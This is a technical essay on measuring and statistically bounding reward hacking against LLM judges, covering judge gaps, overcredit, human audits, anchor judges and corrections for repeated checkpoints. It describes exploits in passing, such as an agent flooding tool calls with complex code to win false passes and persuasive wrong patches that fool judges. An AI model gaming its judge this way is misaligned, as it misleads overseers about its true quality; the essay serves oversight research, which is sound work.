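# Can audits and frozen judges guarantee limits on reward exploitation?

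## What would it mean to bound how much a policy exploits its judge?

Reinforcement learning changes a model so that its outputs earn more reward. In mathematics and coding, a program can often compute that reward by checking the answer. Elsewhere, developers increasingly have a second language model, called an LLM judge, score the output. The judge's score is only a rough proxy for what people want, so a model in training can drift towards outputs that the judge overrates, which researchers call reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) traces much of it to compression. An evaluator reduces many human requirements to a single number, so sound work and fabricated work can score the same, and training then favours whichever is easier to produce.

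*Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents, describes a crude case in which an agent learned to write strings of increasingly complex code into its tool calls, which overwhelmed the LLM judge and led it to give false passes. An extra check on style stopped this, but patching one exploit gives little information about how much exploitation remains. A bound would set a numerical upper limit on that amount, which holds with a stated probability.

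### The loop and its side channels

Take a coding agent that fixes bugs, with a judge that passes or fails each attempt. The loop runs like this:

1. The agent receives a bug report and a code repository, and works until it submits a patch. One complete attempt is an episode.
2. The training judge, a language model, reads the episode and returns a score T between 0 and 1. For the coding agent T is 1 (pass) or 0 (fail).
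3. The training algorithm updates the agent's policy, its rule for choosing what to do, so that high-scoring episodes become likelier. The team saves checkpoints, copies of the policy at particular moments. The base policy is the one from before any training against the judge.
4. On the side, an anchor judge scores a sample of episodes. This second judge stays frozen, and its score A never enters the reward.
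5. Human auditors score a smaller sample. Their score H serves as the reference for true quality.

Published experiments fill the last two roles in different ways. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, checked final answers against held-out solutions that the judge never saw. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used a panel of three frontier models only for evaluation. They describe the panel as a stronger reference than the training judge, but not as ground truth. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, used the task of explaining the decisions of access-control policies over 124,416 possible contexts, which is small enough for a program to compute the true reward exactly.

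A team with a coding agent usually has none of these advantages. It has reviewers who read patches and sometimes misjudge them. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, treats true reward as an idealisation and asks each study to state what its independent evaluation measures. For the coding agent, it measures the verdict a human auditor would give.

### Gap, exploitation and overcredit

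The judge gap of a policy π is its average training-judge score minus the average score humans would give the same episodes:

g(π) = E[T] − E[H]

Wahi defines the same signed quantity, and suggests also reporting its growth from the base policy π₀, g(π) − g(π₀). Exploitation is this growth. Subtracting the base gap matters because a judge can be generous before anyone trains against it, and that generosity is miscalibration, which training did not cause. (The "proxy gap" of Wang and colleagues runs the other way, true score minus proxy, so signs need care when comparing papers.)

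With pass/fail scores the gap has a simple anatomy. T − H equals +1 when the judge passes an episode that the auditor fails, −1 when the judge fails one that the auditor passes, and 0 when they agree. Averaging over episodes gives

g(π) = P(T = 1, H = 0) − P(T = 0, H = 1)

The first term is the overcredit rate, the share of all episodes that the judge passes and a human auditor fails. The second is the rate at which the judge wrongly fails episodes. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) defines a hack in coding in nearly the same way as overcredit, as a solution that scores high on the proxy tests and low on the gold test suite.

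Zhou writes the identity with conditional rates. If q is the true pass rate, the gap is (1 − q) times the judge's false-positive rate on wrong answers, minus q times its false-negative rate on right ones. In one of his experiments, a small Qwen3 model wrote programs and judged them itself, with hidden unit tests as the reference. At the start, 30.1% of the programs were right, and the judge accepted 44.5% of the wrong ones, so the overcredit rate was about 31% of all episodes. The measured gap was 27.5 points, which means that right programs the judge rejected made up roughly 4% of episodes. All of this gap is base gap rather than exploitation, because it was measured before any training against the judge.

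The identity implies that the gap can never exceed 1 − q, because overcredit cannot exceed the share of episodes that really fail. A policy that is right 95% of the time can therefore have a gap of at most 5 points. The two terms can also cancel. If overcredit and wrong failures both rise by 9 points, exploitation is zero even though the judge has become much less accurate. A team that reports only the gap would miss this, so it should also report the overcredit rate.

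### Why a bound on exploitation is not a bound on harm

The gap is the difference between two averages and does not determine either one. In the invented example below, each row describes 100 episodes from the coding agent, and all three trained policies show the same exploitation of 10 points.

| Policy | Both pass | Judge passes, human fails | Judge fails, human passes | Both fail | Judge pass rate | Human pass rate | Gap |
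| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | 47 | 8 | 3 | 42 | 55% | 50% | 5 |
| Run A | 60 | 17 | 2 | 21 | 77% | 62% | 15 |
| Run B | 48 | 17 | 2 | 33 | 65% | 50% | 15 |
| Run C | 42 | 17 | 2 | 39 | 59% | 44% | 15 |

Quality rises by 12 points in run A, stays level in run B and falls by 6 in run C. What separates them is how much the judge's own score rose, because by definition

change in true quality = change in judge score − exploitation

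A team can combine a bound on exploitation with the reward curve to get a lower limit on the change in true quality. If the judge's score rose by 10 points and exploitation is at most 6, true quality rose by at least 4. If the score rose by only 3, true quality could have fallen by as much as 3.

Real runs show all three patterns. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical questions against a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, the training reward rose sharply, while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. On an outside medical benchmark, the same run's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, so a single run can pass from the first pattern to the third. Zhou found the remaining pattern, level accuracy, on grade-school mathematics, with a model that judged its own answers and had its written reasoning suppressed to keep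 accuracy low. The judge's pass rate rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while accuracy moved from 20.9% to 20.2%. The gap between them grew from about 51 points to 73.5, so exploitation was about 23 points.

Arunkumar and colleagues give a clear case of true reward declining, though with a hand-built checker instead of an LLM judge. The checker tested whether the reasons a model cited were enough to settle a decision, but not whether they were all relevant. The policy learned to cite eight features when three determined the decision. True reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667, while the checker's score was 0.940. In the same study, a run against an LLM judge ended with a true reward of 0.865, level with runs trained on the exact reward. Training against a judge therefore need not end in exploitation, though this result comes from a single run.

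None of these numbers measures severity either. A wrongly passed patch counts as one overcredited episode whether it mishandles a rare input or wipes a customer's database.

### Alarms, estimates and guarantees

People who monitor such a loop make claims of very different strength, often from the same dashboard.

An alarm means that something changed. For example, the training judge and the anchor judge may have disagreed on more episodes this week than last. Someone should then investigate.

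The usefulness of an estimate such as "the gap is about 4 points" depends on details the figure leaves out, such as whether it came from fifty audits or five thousand. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in model evaluation, lists what a defensible report of reward hacking should state: the unit of analysis, the model's opportunity to inspect tests or scoring code, the number of independent runs, the rule for deciding what counts as an exploit, and whether the behaviour persists once someone closes the loophole. The unit matters because rates with different denominators can't be compared directly. Mahmoud and colleagues report an "exploitation rate" that rose from 39% to 65% in their medical run. It covers only the grading criteria that the policy had newly satisfied since the previous checkpoint, and measures the share of these that all three panel models rejected. This is a sensible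 measure, but it isn't comparable with an overcredit rate over all episodes.

A guarantee has the form "the gap is at most 6 points, except with probability 5%." The team calculates the 6 from a sample of audits, and the 5% means that at most 5% of the samples it might have drawn would have produced a limit below the true gap. The 5% isn't the probability that this agent is cheating, and it doesn't limit how far below the true gap those limits could fall.

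A silent alarm could guarantee that the gap is small only if someone had shown that the alarm rings with probability at least 95% whenever the gap exceeds 6 points, whatever exploit causes it. Detectors come only with a detection rate averaged over exploits that researchers already knew about, and a policy under training may find others.

An anchor judge has the same weakness. Zhou had other models re-score the wrong answers from his mathematics experiment. The model's own judging accepted 65% of them before training and 91% after. Gemma, a model from a different family, accepted 76% before and 92% after. A team using Gemma as its anchor would have seen the gap between the two judges' acceptance rates for wrong answers shrink while the policy got better at fooling both.

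### The Evaluator Stress Test

The best-documented detector for this setting shows how much an alarm can offer. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, published in the Findings of ACL 2026, start from the idea that real quality should survive a change of presentation. Their test takes an output and makes five versions with altered layout (bullets for paragraphs, headers removed) and the same meaning, then five with altered content and the same layout. The average score lost under the layout changes is Δfmt, and the average lost under the content changes is Δcnt. The test statistic is

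G = Δfmt / (Δfmt + Δcnt + ε)

with ε a small constant. A value above a threshold, 0.6 in their preferred setting, raises a flag, since most of the score then seems to hang on layout. Automatic checks on similarity and entailment screen out rewrites that changed the meaning. The full detector adds a tracker of the correlation between judge and human scores, plus a check on the validity of reasoning. A coding team would have to devise its own rewrites, perhaps new comments around unchanged code.

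On language-model tasks, the headline precision is 74.2% and the recall is 78.6%, so about three in four flags were right and the detector missed about one in five gamed outputs. These figures deserve some caution because they match the paper's result for summarisation under a GPT-4 judge, while its tables give 71.7% and 75.2% for the full detector over all 1,200 human-labelled outputs. The detector is still useful as an alarm, since its warnings came a median of three checkpoints before human raters' preference for the model's outputs dropped below one half. When flags triggered countermeasures, such as a penalty on exploitative formatting, the human win rate rose from 52.1% to 60.4%.

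The chance that an unflagged output is gamed depends on how common gaming is, which is what the team wanted to find out. In the benchmark, 17.1% of outputs were gamed, and the detector wrongly flagged 6.2% of honest ones. At the headline recall, about 4.5% of unflagged outputs were gamed. If training raised the gamed share to one half and the detector performed just as well, about 19% of unflagged outputs would be gamed.

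The detector also won't perform equally well on every exploit. Akter and colleagues tested three that don't depend on layout (confident hallucination, flattery and invented citations), and the stress test alone caught between 11% and 18% of them. The full detector caught 70–75%, mostly because of the correlation tracker. That tracker uses human scores, so the protection again depends on audits. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise finds that work on detectors has left exploits of meaning, such as flattery and self-praise, largely unexplored where an LLM judge grades against a rubric.

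The stress test does have a theorem behind it, but the theorem bounds the expected gap between judge and human score only from below, never from above. If G exceeds the threshold τ, the expected gap is at least τ/(1 − τ) · Δcnt, minus an allowance of up to 0.15 for rewrites that altered quality and a further term for errors in the checks. If G does not exceed τ, the theorem gives no bound at all.

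Even the lower bound looks doubtful. The printed proof drops a term, the difference between judge and human scores on the reformatted output, so it relies on an unstated assumption that the judge does not underrate that version. Suppose the judge correctly scores an output at 0.8, but gives the reformatted version 0.5 and the version with altered content 0.7. G is then 0.75, which raises a flag, and with perfect rewrites the theorem implies a gap of at least 0.15, although the true gap is zero.

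### Which policy, and which probability

A guarantee has to specify which policy it covers. A saved checkpoint doesn't change, so auditors can draw fresh episodes from it, and the uncertainty is mostly sampling error. One more update produces a different policy. Audits of the old checkpoint bound the new policy's gap only if we also assume limits on how far the update moved the policy and how badly the judge can err on the outputs it now favours.

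If the base policy uses some exploit once in 10,000 episodes, an audit of 500 episodes has about a 5% chance of containing it. Training can then make that exploit common. Wahi makes the same point about calibration, where a class of mistakes can be too rare to affect a judge's measured accuracy and still dominate the optimised policy's behaviour. He warns against assuming, without saying so, that a guarantee established on one distribution still holds on the distribution that optimisation produces.

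A guarantee can also be either high-probability or marginal. A high-probability guarantee holds except with a stated small probability δ over the data drawn. A marginal guarantee holds only on average over the data drawn. Suppose the coding team uses an audit sample to tune a filter that holds back suspicious passes, and wants an overcredit rate of at most 5% after filtering. If half of all possible audit samples lead to a filter that leaves 1% overcredit and the other half to one that leaves 9%, the average is 5% and the marginal guarantee holds. But the team has an even chance of running the 9% filter, and it cannot tell from the guarantee which filter it has. A high-probability guarantee with δ = 5% would allow a rate above 5% in at most one audit sample in twenty.

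The marginal and high-probability guarantees each imply a weak form of the other. A rate of at most 5%, except with probability 5%, means an average of at most 9.75%, even if overcredit is total in the bad draws. By Markov's inequality, an average of 5% still permits a rate of 50% or more, but in at most one draw in ten. A marginal guarantee can suit a company that repeats the same procedure over hundreds of runs and cares about the total. A team making one claim about one agent has only one audit sample, so it needs a high-probability guarantee.

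## How tightly can human audits and a frozen judge bound exploitation at one checkpoint?

To audit a single checkpoint, the team has the coding agent attempt a random sample of the tasks it is meant to handle, and auditors score the attempts.

### Audits alone

Hoeffding's inequality (1963) needs only independent scores that stay within a known range. If n scores lie in an interval of width R then, except with probability δ, the true mean exceeds the sample mean by at most

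R · √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

We call this the margin. To get a margin of ε, the team needs n = R² · ln(1/δ) / 2ε² audits. At 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is about 3. The overcredit rate is the average of a quantity that is either 0 or 1, so R = 1, and a margin of 0.05 requires about 600 audits. The difference T − H ranges from −1 to 1, so R = 2, and the same margin requires about 2,400 audits.

For the gap, the team can avoid that factor of four. The training judge takes little compute, so the team can estimate E[T] almost exactly by averaging T over tens of thousands of episodes. Auditors are then needed only to estimate E[H], and about 600 audits are enough because H has range 1. Exploitation needs more audits because it compares two policies. The inequality requires about 1,200 audits of the trained policy and another 1,200 of the base policy to bound the difference between their human averages.

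Hoeffding's inequality has to hold even for the most variable scores the range permits, so its bound is looser than necessary when overcredit is rare. The Clopper–Pearson limit (1934) uses the exact binomial distribution. If auditors find k overcredited episodes among n, the upper limit is the overcredit rate at which they would find k or fewer with probability δ. For k = 0, solving (1 − p)ⁿ = δ gives p = 1 − δ^(1/n). At 95% confidence this is close to 3/n, the "rule of three".

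| Audits | Hoeffding margin for overcredit rate | Hoeffding margin for T − H | Clopper–Pearson limit if no audit shows overcredit | Clopper–Pearson limit if 2% of audits do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 12.2 points | 24.5 points | 3.0% | 6.2% |
| 300 | 7.1 points | 14.1 points | 1.0% | 3.9% |
| 600 | 5.0 points | 10.0 points | 0.5% | 3.2% |
| 2,400 | 2.5 points | 5.0 points | 0.12% | 2.5% |

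With pass/fail scores, the gap never exceeds the overcredit rate, so 59 audits with no overcredited episodes limit the gap to 5 points. Auditing only the episodes that the judge passed gives a tighter limit from the same number of audits, because no other episodes can be overcredited. If the judge passes 60% of episodes, 300 audits of passed episodes with no overcredit limit the overcredit rate to 0.6%, compared with 1% when the audits are drawn from all episodes.

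These bounds depend on how the team picks the episodes to audit. Auditing the ones that look suspicious will turn up more exploits, but their average no longer represents the policy unless the team reweights each episode by its chance of selection. Repeated attempts at the same task also provide less information than the same number of independent audits. If 600 audits consist of ten attempts at each of sixty tasks, and the correlation between attempts at one task is 0.3, they provide only as much information as about 160 independent audits.

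### Rare and severe cases

Even when the average is small, rare failures can cause most of the harm. If 600 audits find no patch that wipes a customer's database, the true rate could still be 0.5%. At 10,000 patches a day, that would mean fifty wiped databases daily. Lowering the upper limit to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 audits with no such patch.

Giving each failure a severity score and bounding the average score requires more audits. If a minor bug scores 1 and a wiped database scores 1,000, the range is 1,000, and Hoeffding's inequality needs about 1.5 million audits for a margin of 1. Counting the severe cases separately takes far fewer. If 3,000 audits find no wiped databases, the limit on their rate is 0.1%, so they add at most 1 to the average score. Even so, 3,000 careful code reviews is a lot of work to show that one kind of accident happens at most 0.1% of the time.

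### What the anchor judge adds

The anchor judge can score as many episodes as the agent can produce. It enters through an identity that holds for every episode:

T − H = (T − A) + (A − H)

The team can measure the average of T − A, the disagreement between the two judges, on unlimited episodes, but it needs humans to measure the average of A − H. Mistakes that the anchor shares with the training judge, like Gemma's in Zhou's experiment, cancel out of T − A and appear only in A − H, so an anchor alone cannot bound exploitation.

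High agreement with humans is weak support for trusting a judge's scores, though it is common to check agreement once and then rely on them. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes a researcher who reports a weighted Cohen's κ of 0.7 (a measure of agreement corrected for chance) and then runs the statistics on raw judge scores. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove that a judge whose agreement rate with the truth is r can still be off by 1 − r on average, in either direction, for a wide range of true scores. So 90% agreement is compatible with a bias of 10 points, as large as the exploitation in the invented runs A to C. The bias is largest when all the disagreements go the same way, and training against a judge pushes them that way.

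### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, built an estimator on this kind of split. They had in mind scientists with a few careful measurements and a great many machine predictions, but an anchor judge can fill the predictor's place. To estimate true quality, the team averages the anchor's score over a large batch of N unaudited episodes, and then subtracts the anchor's average error on n audited ones:

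estimate of E[H] = (average of A over N) − (average of A − H over n)

Its variance is

σ²(A − H)/n + σ²(A)/N

where σ² stands for the variance of a single score. For the judge gap, the estimate is the average of T − A over the large batch plus the average of A − H over the audits, so σ²(T − A) replaces σ²(A) in the second term. With N in the tens of thousands that term is negligible. Human audits alone have variance σ²(H)/n. The anchor helps, then, if its errors vary less from episode to episode than the human scores do.

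Humans passed 50% of episodes in run B from the earlier table, so the variance of H is 0.25. If the anchor passes and humans fail in 8% of all episodes, and the anchor fails and humans pass in 2%, then A − H is nonzero in 10% of episodes and averages 0.06. Its variance is therefore 0.10 − 0.0036, or about 0.096. The variance of H is about 2.6 times as large, so 386 audits with the anchor are as precise as 1,000 without it. With 600 audits, the one-sided 95% margin under the usual normal approximation is 2.1 points with the anchor and 3.4 without.

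The method requires audited and unaudited episodes to be independent draws from the same distribution, and the anchor not to have been tuned on the audit data, but it assumes nothing about the anchor's accuracy. Fresh episodes from one checkpoint and a frozen anchor satisfy both requirements. *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) checked the method independently, mostly on linear regression, and found that its intervals had valid coverage. An older method for the same purpose had valid coverage only under very strong assumptions.

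For a strict guarantee, Angelopoulos and colleagues divide the permitted error between the two averages. A team that permits 5% in total might allow 4.5% for the limit on A − H and 0.5% for the limit from the large batch. A strict guarantee can require a much wider margin. The 2.1-point margin relies on the normal approximation, which is good at several hundred audits but doesn't guarantee 5% at any particular number. If the team instead puts exact Clopper–Pearson limits on the anchor's two kinds of error, at 2.5% each, 600 audits give a margin of about 3.4 points, the same as exact limits on H alone. Hoeffding's inequality gives an even wider margin, since A − H has range 2. Sharper finite-sample methods narrow the margin somewhat, but a team that wants a strict guarantee from a few hundred audits shouldn't expect the anchor to help much.

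### How little a judge can save

The example above favors the anchor because the agent failed half its tasks and the anchor was wrong on only a tenth. Suppose the agent improves until humans pass 92% of its patches, while the anchor still disagrees with them on 10% of episodes (passing 4% that humans fail and failing 6% that humans pass). Six of every ten failures the anchor reports are now mistakes. H has a variance of 0.074 and A − H a variance of 0.0996, so using the anchor requires about 35% more audits than estimating from human audits alone.

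Dorner and colleagues describe a standard fix, which gives the anchor's scores a weight λ between 0 (ignore them) and 1 (the estimator above). The best weight never increases the variance. Here the best weight is 0.36, and 845 audits with the anchor then give the same variance as 1,000 without it. In run B, the best weight would have reduced the 386 audits to about 350.

Their main result shows that a saving this small is normal for strong models. If the evaluated model has true pass rate q, and the judge's verdicts agree with the truth at a rate of at least 50% but no more than q, then the squared correlation ρ² between the judge's scores and the true scores is at most one half. No unbiased estimator can reduce the variance by more than a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²), so such a judge can at best double the effective number of human labels, however many verdicts it supplies.

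The proof covers pass/fail scores and labels sampled uniformly at random. It treats the judge as a black box and does not model which tasks the judge gets wrong. For judges that return a probability instead of a verdict, the same limit has been proved for prediction-powered inference, but not for every unbiased estimator. The limit loosens as the judge becomes more accurate relative to the model it evaluates. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could reduce the number of human labels needed by up to a factor of four.

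The paper's experiments suggest that savings are smaller in practice. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and MT-Bench, where experts compare chatbot answers, the largest possible saving from pass/fail verdicts stayed below a factor of two in every case but one. The exception was Llama-2-7B, which is far weaker than the flagship models that judged it. Using the judge's probabilities increased the savings somewhat, and the saving for a model about 5% less accurate than its judge then slightly exceeded two. The models date from 2023 and 2024, but the theorem depends only on how the judge compares with the model it evaluates.

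The limit can be avoided if judging is much easier than doing the task, or if a team has enough data to train a specialised evaluator. It isn't obvious that either condition holds for patches to a large code base, where a reviewer has to understand much of what the author did. A successful training run also raises the agent's pass rate while the anchor stays the same, so the anchor tends to save the most human labels early on, when there is the least exploitation to find. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) offers a way to calculate how many human labels a target precision requires when judge ratings assist, and it keeps expert ratings as the standard for safety assessment.

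### Correcting for a judge's error rates

Dorner's limit counts human labels on the model under evaluation. A team might try to avoid it by reusing labels from an earlier checkpoint. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025; ICML 2026) gives a method that allows this under one condition.

The method adapts a 1978 correction for medical screening tests, due to Rogan and Gladen. A judge's sensitivity is the share of right answers that it passes, and its specificity is the share of wrong answers that it fails. If q is the true pass rate, the judge's pass rate p is

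p = sensitivity · q + (1 − specificity) · (1 − q)

and solving for q gives

q = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7, a pass rate of 0.60 corrects to (0.60 + 0.70 − 1)/0.60 = 0.50. These error rates are realistic. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors in reinforcement learning, cites an LLM verifier that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones on a mathematics benchmark, giving it a specificity of about 0.66 and a sensitivity of about 0.84.

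The team estimates both rates from human-labelled calibration examples, m₁ of them right and m₀ wrong. The corrected estimate then has approximate variance

[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − q)² · spec(1 − spec)/m₀ + q² · sens(1 − sens)/m₁ ] / (sens + spec − 1)²

where n is the number of episodes that only the judge scored. The divisor matters a great deal. For the judge above it is 0.36, so the variance nearly triples, and it approaches zero as the judge approaches guessing. In 10,000 simulations with this judge, 1,000 judged examples and 200 calibration labels, intervals built from the formula (with small adjustments for sample size) covered the true value close to 95% of the time. Intervals around the raw pass rate covered it almost never, except at a few values of q where the two kinds of error happened to cancel.

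For a single checkpoint with fresh human labels, the correction usually makes poor use of them. At a true pass rate of 50%, this judge with the correction needs about 1,670 human labels, split evenly between right and wrong answers, to match 1,000 human labels with no judge. Prediction-powered inference with the best weight needs 625. A judge with equal sensitivity and specificity must reach about 85% on both before the correction can beat human labels alone at any pass rate. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two models' answers, and none met their condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares the two families of estimator and derives conditions under which the prediction-powered kind has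 strictly smaller variance in large samples.

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) turns the correction into a pass/fail test of whether the model's failure rate is below some tolerance. Suppose the tolerance is 25%, the judge flags 90% of failures and 10% of good outputs, and there are 10,000 judged outputs and 100 human labels, of which 25 are failures. A model exactly at the tolerance would have 30% of its outputs flagged. To allow for uncertainty about the judge, the model passes only if its flagged rate is below 25.0%, which corresponds to a corrected failure rate of 18.8%. A similar test using only the 100 human labels would require a failure rate below 17.9%, so adding the 10,000 verdicts loosens the requirement by about one percentage point.

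The abstract of *Noisy but Valid* promises control of false certification in finite samples, but the theorem adds an error term that shrinks only with the square root of the sample sizes, so a nominal 5% false-certification rate is approximate. The paper acknowledges that the approximation may not hold when failures are rare and suggests Clopper–Pearson limits for such cases. In its experiments, prediction-powered tests typically did better than the paper's own test. The paper's claimed advantage for modelling the judge's error rates is that this shows a team what is wrong with its judge.

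### What optimisation does to the correction

The correction is useful for a training run because it tolerates a change in the agent's true quality. Lee and colleagues show that it stays unbiased when the share of right answers differs between the calibration and test data, whereas prediction-powered inference with the old labels becomes biased. They assume that the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, because the same judge with the same prompt usually scores both datasets.

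Measuring a frozen judge's specificity once isn't enough for a training run, because specificity is an average over the wrong answers a particular policy produces and can change as the policy does. Suppose the judge fails 80% of plain wrong patches but only 20% of persuasive ones. If one wrong patch in six is persuasive, specificity is 0.7. If training raises that share to one in two, specificity drops to 0.5, even though the judge still fails the same percentage of each kind.

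Suppose that happens to the coding agent while its true quality stays at 0.50. The judge's pass rate becomes 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70. The old correction gives (0.70 + 0.70 − 1)/0.60 = 0.67, so the team wrongly reports a 17-point improvement. The real gap has grown from 10 points to 20, which means exploitation is 10 points, but the corrected figures show the gap shrinking from 10 points to about 3.

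With 200 old calibration labels and 1,000 judged episodes, the confidence interval runs from roughly 57% to 76%, which excludes the true value. More old labels would only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

A drop in specificity from 0.7 to 0.5 is plausible. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated their medical run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share of newly credited criteria that were wrong rose by about 25 percentage points, as it had with the smaller policy. *Checking the Checkers* cites tests in which single symbols or stock opening phrases raised the average rate of false passes to 80.6% for a Llama-3-70B judge and 14.6% for GPT-4o. Probing the judge for such weaknesses before training isn't enough to predict its specificity afterward, which also depends on what the policy produces. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) points out that a probe measures what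 the judge accepts, while training reinforces only the accepted patterns that the policy produces.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their condition may fail if response length or style affects the judge differently across datasets, and they propose estimating error rates separately for, for example, short and long responses. Separate estimates would fix the example above if the team could recognise a persuasive wrong patch, but a team that could do so reliably would have built that check into the judge.

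Other estimators that reuse old labels do no better. Each assumes that something has stayed constant since the team collected those labels, and they give different answers for the new checkpoint, where the team observes only a 70% pass rate.

| Method, using only labels from the earlier checkpoint | What it assumes | Reported true quality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw pass rate | The judge's errors cancel | 70% |
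| Old human average | True quality is unchanged | 50% |
| Prediction-powered inference | The judge's average error is unchanged | 60% |
| Conditional calibration | Passed work is right as often as before, and so is failed work | 56% |
| Sensitivity and specificity correction | Error rates on right and on wrong work are unchanged | 67% |

The old human average is correct here only because true quality happened to stay level. Suppose the agent had really improved to 67% and the judge's error rates had not changed. The agent's pass rate would still be 70%, and every row of the table would be the same. The team would have identical data whether the agent had improved or exploited the judge, so no formula applied to that data can distinguish the two cases.

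One response is to allow the judge's error rates to vary within a range. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's true- and false-positive rates into a constrained estimation procedure. In the example, if sensitivity is still 0.9 and specificity is between 0.5 and 0.7, a pass rate of 70% means that between 50% and 67% of the patches are correct. These bounds hold if the specificity range is right for the trained policy. If specificity had fallen to 0.3, an agent that never produced a correct patch could have the same pass rate. Ruling that out requires human labels on the trained policy's own output.

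### Labels from the checkpoint itself

About a hundred fresh human audits of the new checkpoint would be enough to distinguish a true quality of 50% from one of 67%, with a 5% chance of error either way.

Auditing new episodes also keeps the bound valid if the anchor is compromised, though the bound becomes less precise. If training has taught the agent to fool the anchor as well, A − H grows, and the auditors' scores on the new episodes include that growth in the estimate. With an anchor that has the same error rates as the judge in the example, the team needs 625 audits to match the precision of 1,000 audits without an anchor. If the anchor's specificity then falls from 0.7 to 0.5, the team needs about 810.

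A bound on exploitation at one checkpoint is sound if the human labels come from that checkpoint (and, for the base gap, from the base policy). The team has to choose the checkpoint before drawing the audit sample, and has to choose the anchor and its prompt using other data, as Feng and colleagues also insist. The bound treats the auditors' labels as correct, so a patch that fools them counts as good. The stated 5% chance that the limit is too low applies to one checkpoint chosen in advance. If the team computes a limit at each of twenty checkpoints and reports the lowest, that chance can be far above 5%.

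## Does the bound hold when audits are repeated throughout training?

Suppose the coding team audits twenty checkpoints during a training run and computes a 95% upper limit on the overcredit rate at each. If every limit has a 5% chance of being too low and each audit uses fresh episodes, there is a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that at least one limit is too low, and the team can't tell which.

Checking one growing sample repeatedly causes the same problem. Suppose the team plans 59 audits of a single checkpoint and will claim a limit of 5% if it finds no overcredit. It finds one overcredited episode, so it extends the sample to 93 audits and finds no more. One in 93 also gives a Clopper–Pearson limit of 5%, so the team makes the claim. If the true rate is just over 5%, a team that works this way makes a false claim about 7.5% of the time, and each further extension would increase that percentage.

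Monitoring software often checks for changes far more frequently. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) studied a test that many teams use to monitor a judge. The test compares recent scores with a baseline after every new observation, at a nominal 5% error rate. It raised a false alarm on 75% of data streams in which nothing had changed.

### Dividing the error among checkpoints

The simplest fix is to divide the permitted failure probability among the checkpoints. If the limit at checkpoint k fails with probability at most δₖ, the chance that any limit fails is at most the sum of the δₖ, whether or not the audits are independent. Splitting 5% evenly across twenty checkpoints gives each 0.25%. For a margin of 5 points, Hoeffding's inequality then requires ln(400)/(2 × 0.05²), or about 1,200 audits per checkpoint, compared with about 600 if there were only one checkpoint. The twenty checkpoints together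 need about 24,000 audits.

Half of those audits come from checking twenty policies instead of one. The stricter error level only doubles the sample at each checkpoint, and the sample grows slowly after that, to about 1,660 audits per checkpoint with 200 checkpoints. If the audits find no overcredit, 117 per checkpoint are enough for a limit of 5%, or 2,340 across all twenty checkpoints.

A team that doesn't know how many checkpoints it will audit can give checkpoint k the share

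δₖ = 6δ / (π²k²)

The series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … sums to π²/6, so these shares never total more than δ, however long training lasts. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026), a method for controlling the risk of language models trained by reinforcement learning, uses this schedule across successive periods of operation. The table shows the audits needed for a 5-point margin when δ = 5%.

| Checkpoint | Equal share | Audits | 1/k² share | Audits |
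| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.25% | 1,200 | 3.0% | 700 |
| 3 | 0.25% | 1,200 | 0.34% | 1,140 |
| 5 | 0.25% | 1,200 | 0.12% | 1,340 |
| 20 | 0.25% | 1,200 | 0.008% | 1,900 |
| 100 | none left | – | 0.0003% | 2,540 |

The 1/k² schedule requires about 31,000 audits over the first twenty checkpoints, so the option to continue indefinitely adds less than a third to the number of audits. Other schedules also work if the team fixes them before the run. *In-Context Pure Exploration in Continuous Decision Spaces* (2026) suggests larger shares for later checkpoints if the team expects those to be better. That would also suit a team that intends to release one of its last checkpoints.

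### Limits that hold after every audit

When auditing a single checkpoint, the team would like to stop as soon as the answer is clear. A confidence sequence allows this. It gives a limit after each audit, and all the limits hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ. The limit at which the team stops therefore holds with at least that probability, whatever the reason for stopping. Statisticians call this guarantee anytime-valid.

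One way to build a confidence sequence is to apply the 1/k² schedule to every audit, as *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) does for experiments on the inner workings of models. A one-sided version needs about 4,000 audits to reach a margin of 5 points, because it gives the limits after 1,000 and 1,001 audits separate shares of the allowed error probability even though the two nearly always fail together. In *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018) instead divide the error probability among blocks of audits that grow geometrically in length. Their simplest formula needs about 1,570 audits for the same margin. They find that a well-chosen confidence sequence stays less than twice as wide as an ordinary interval for a fixed sample size.

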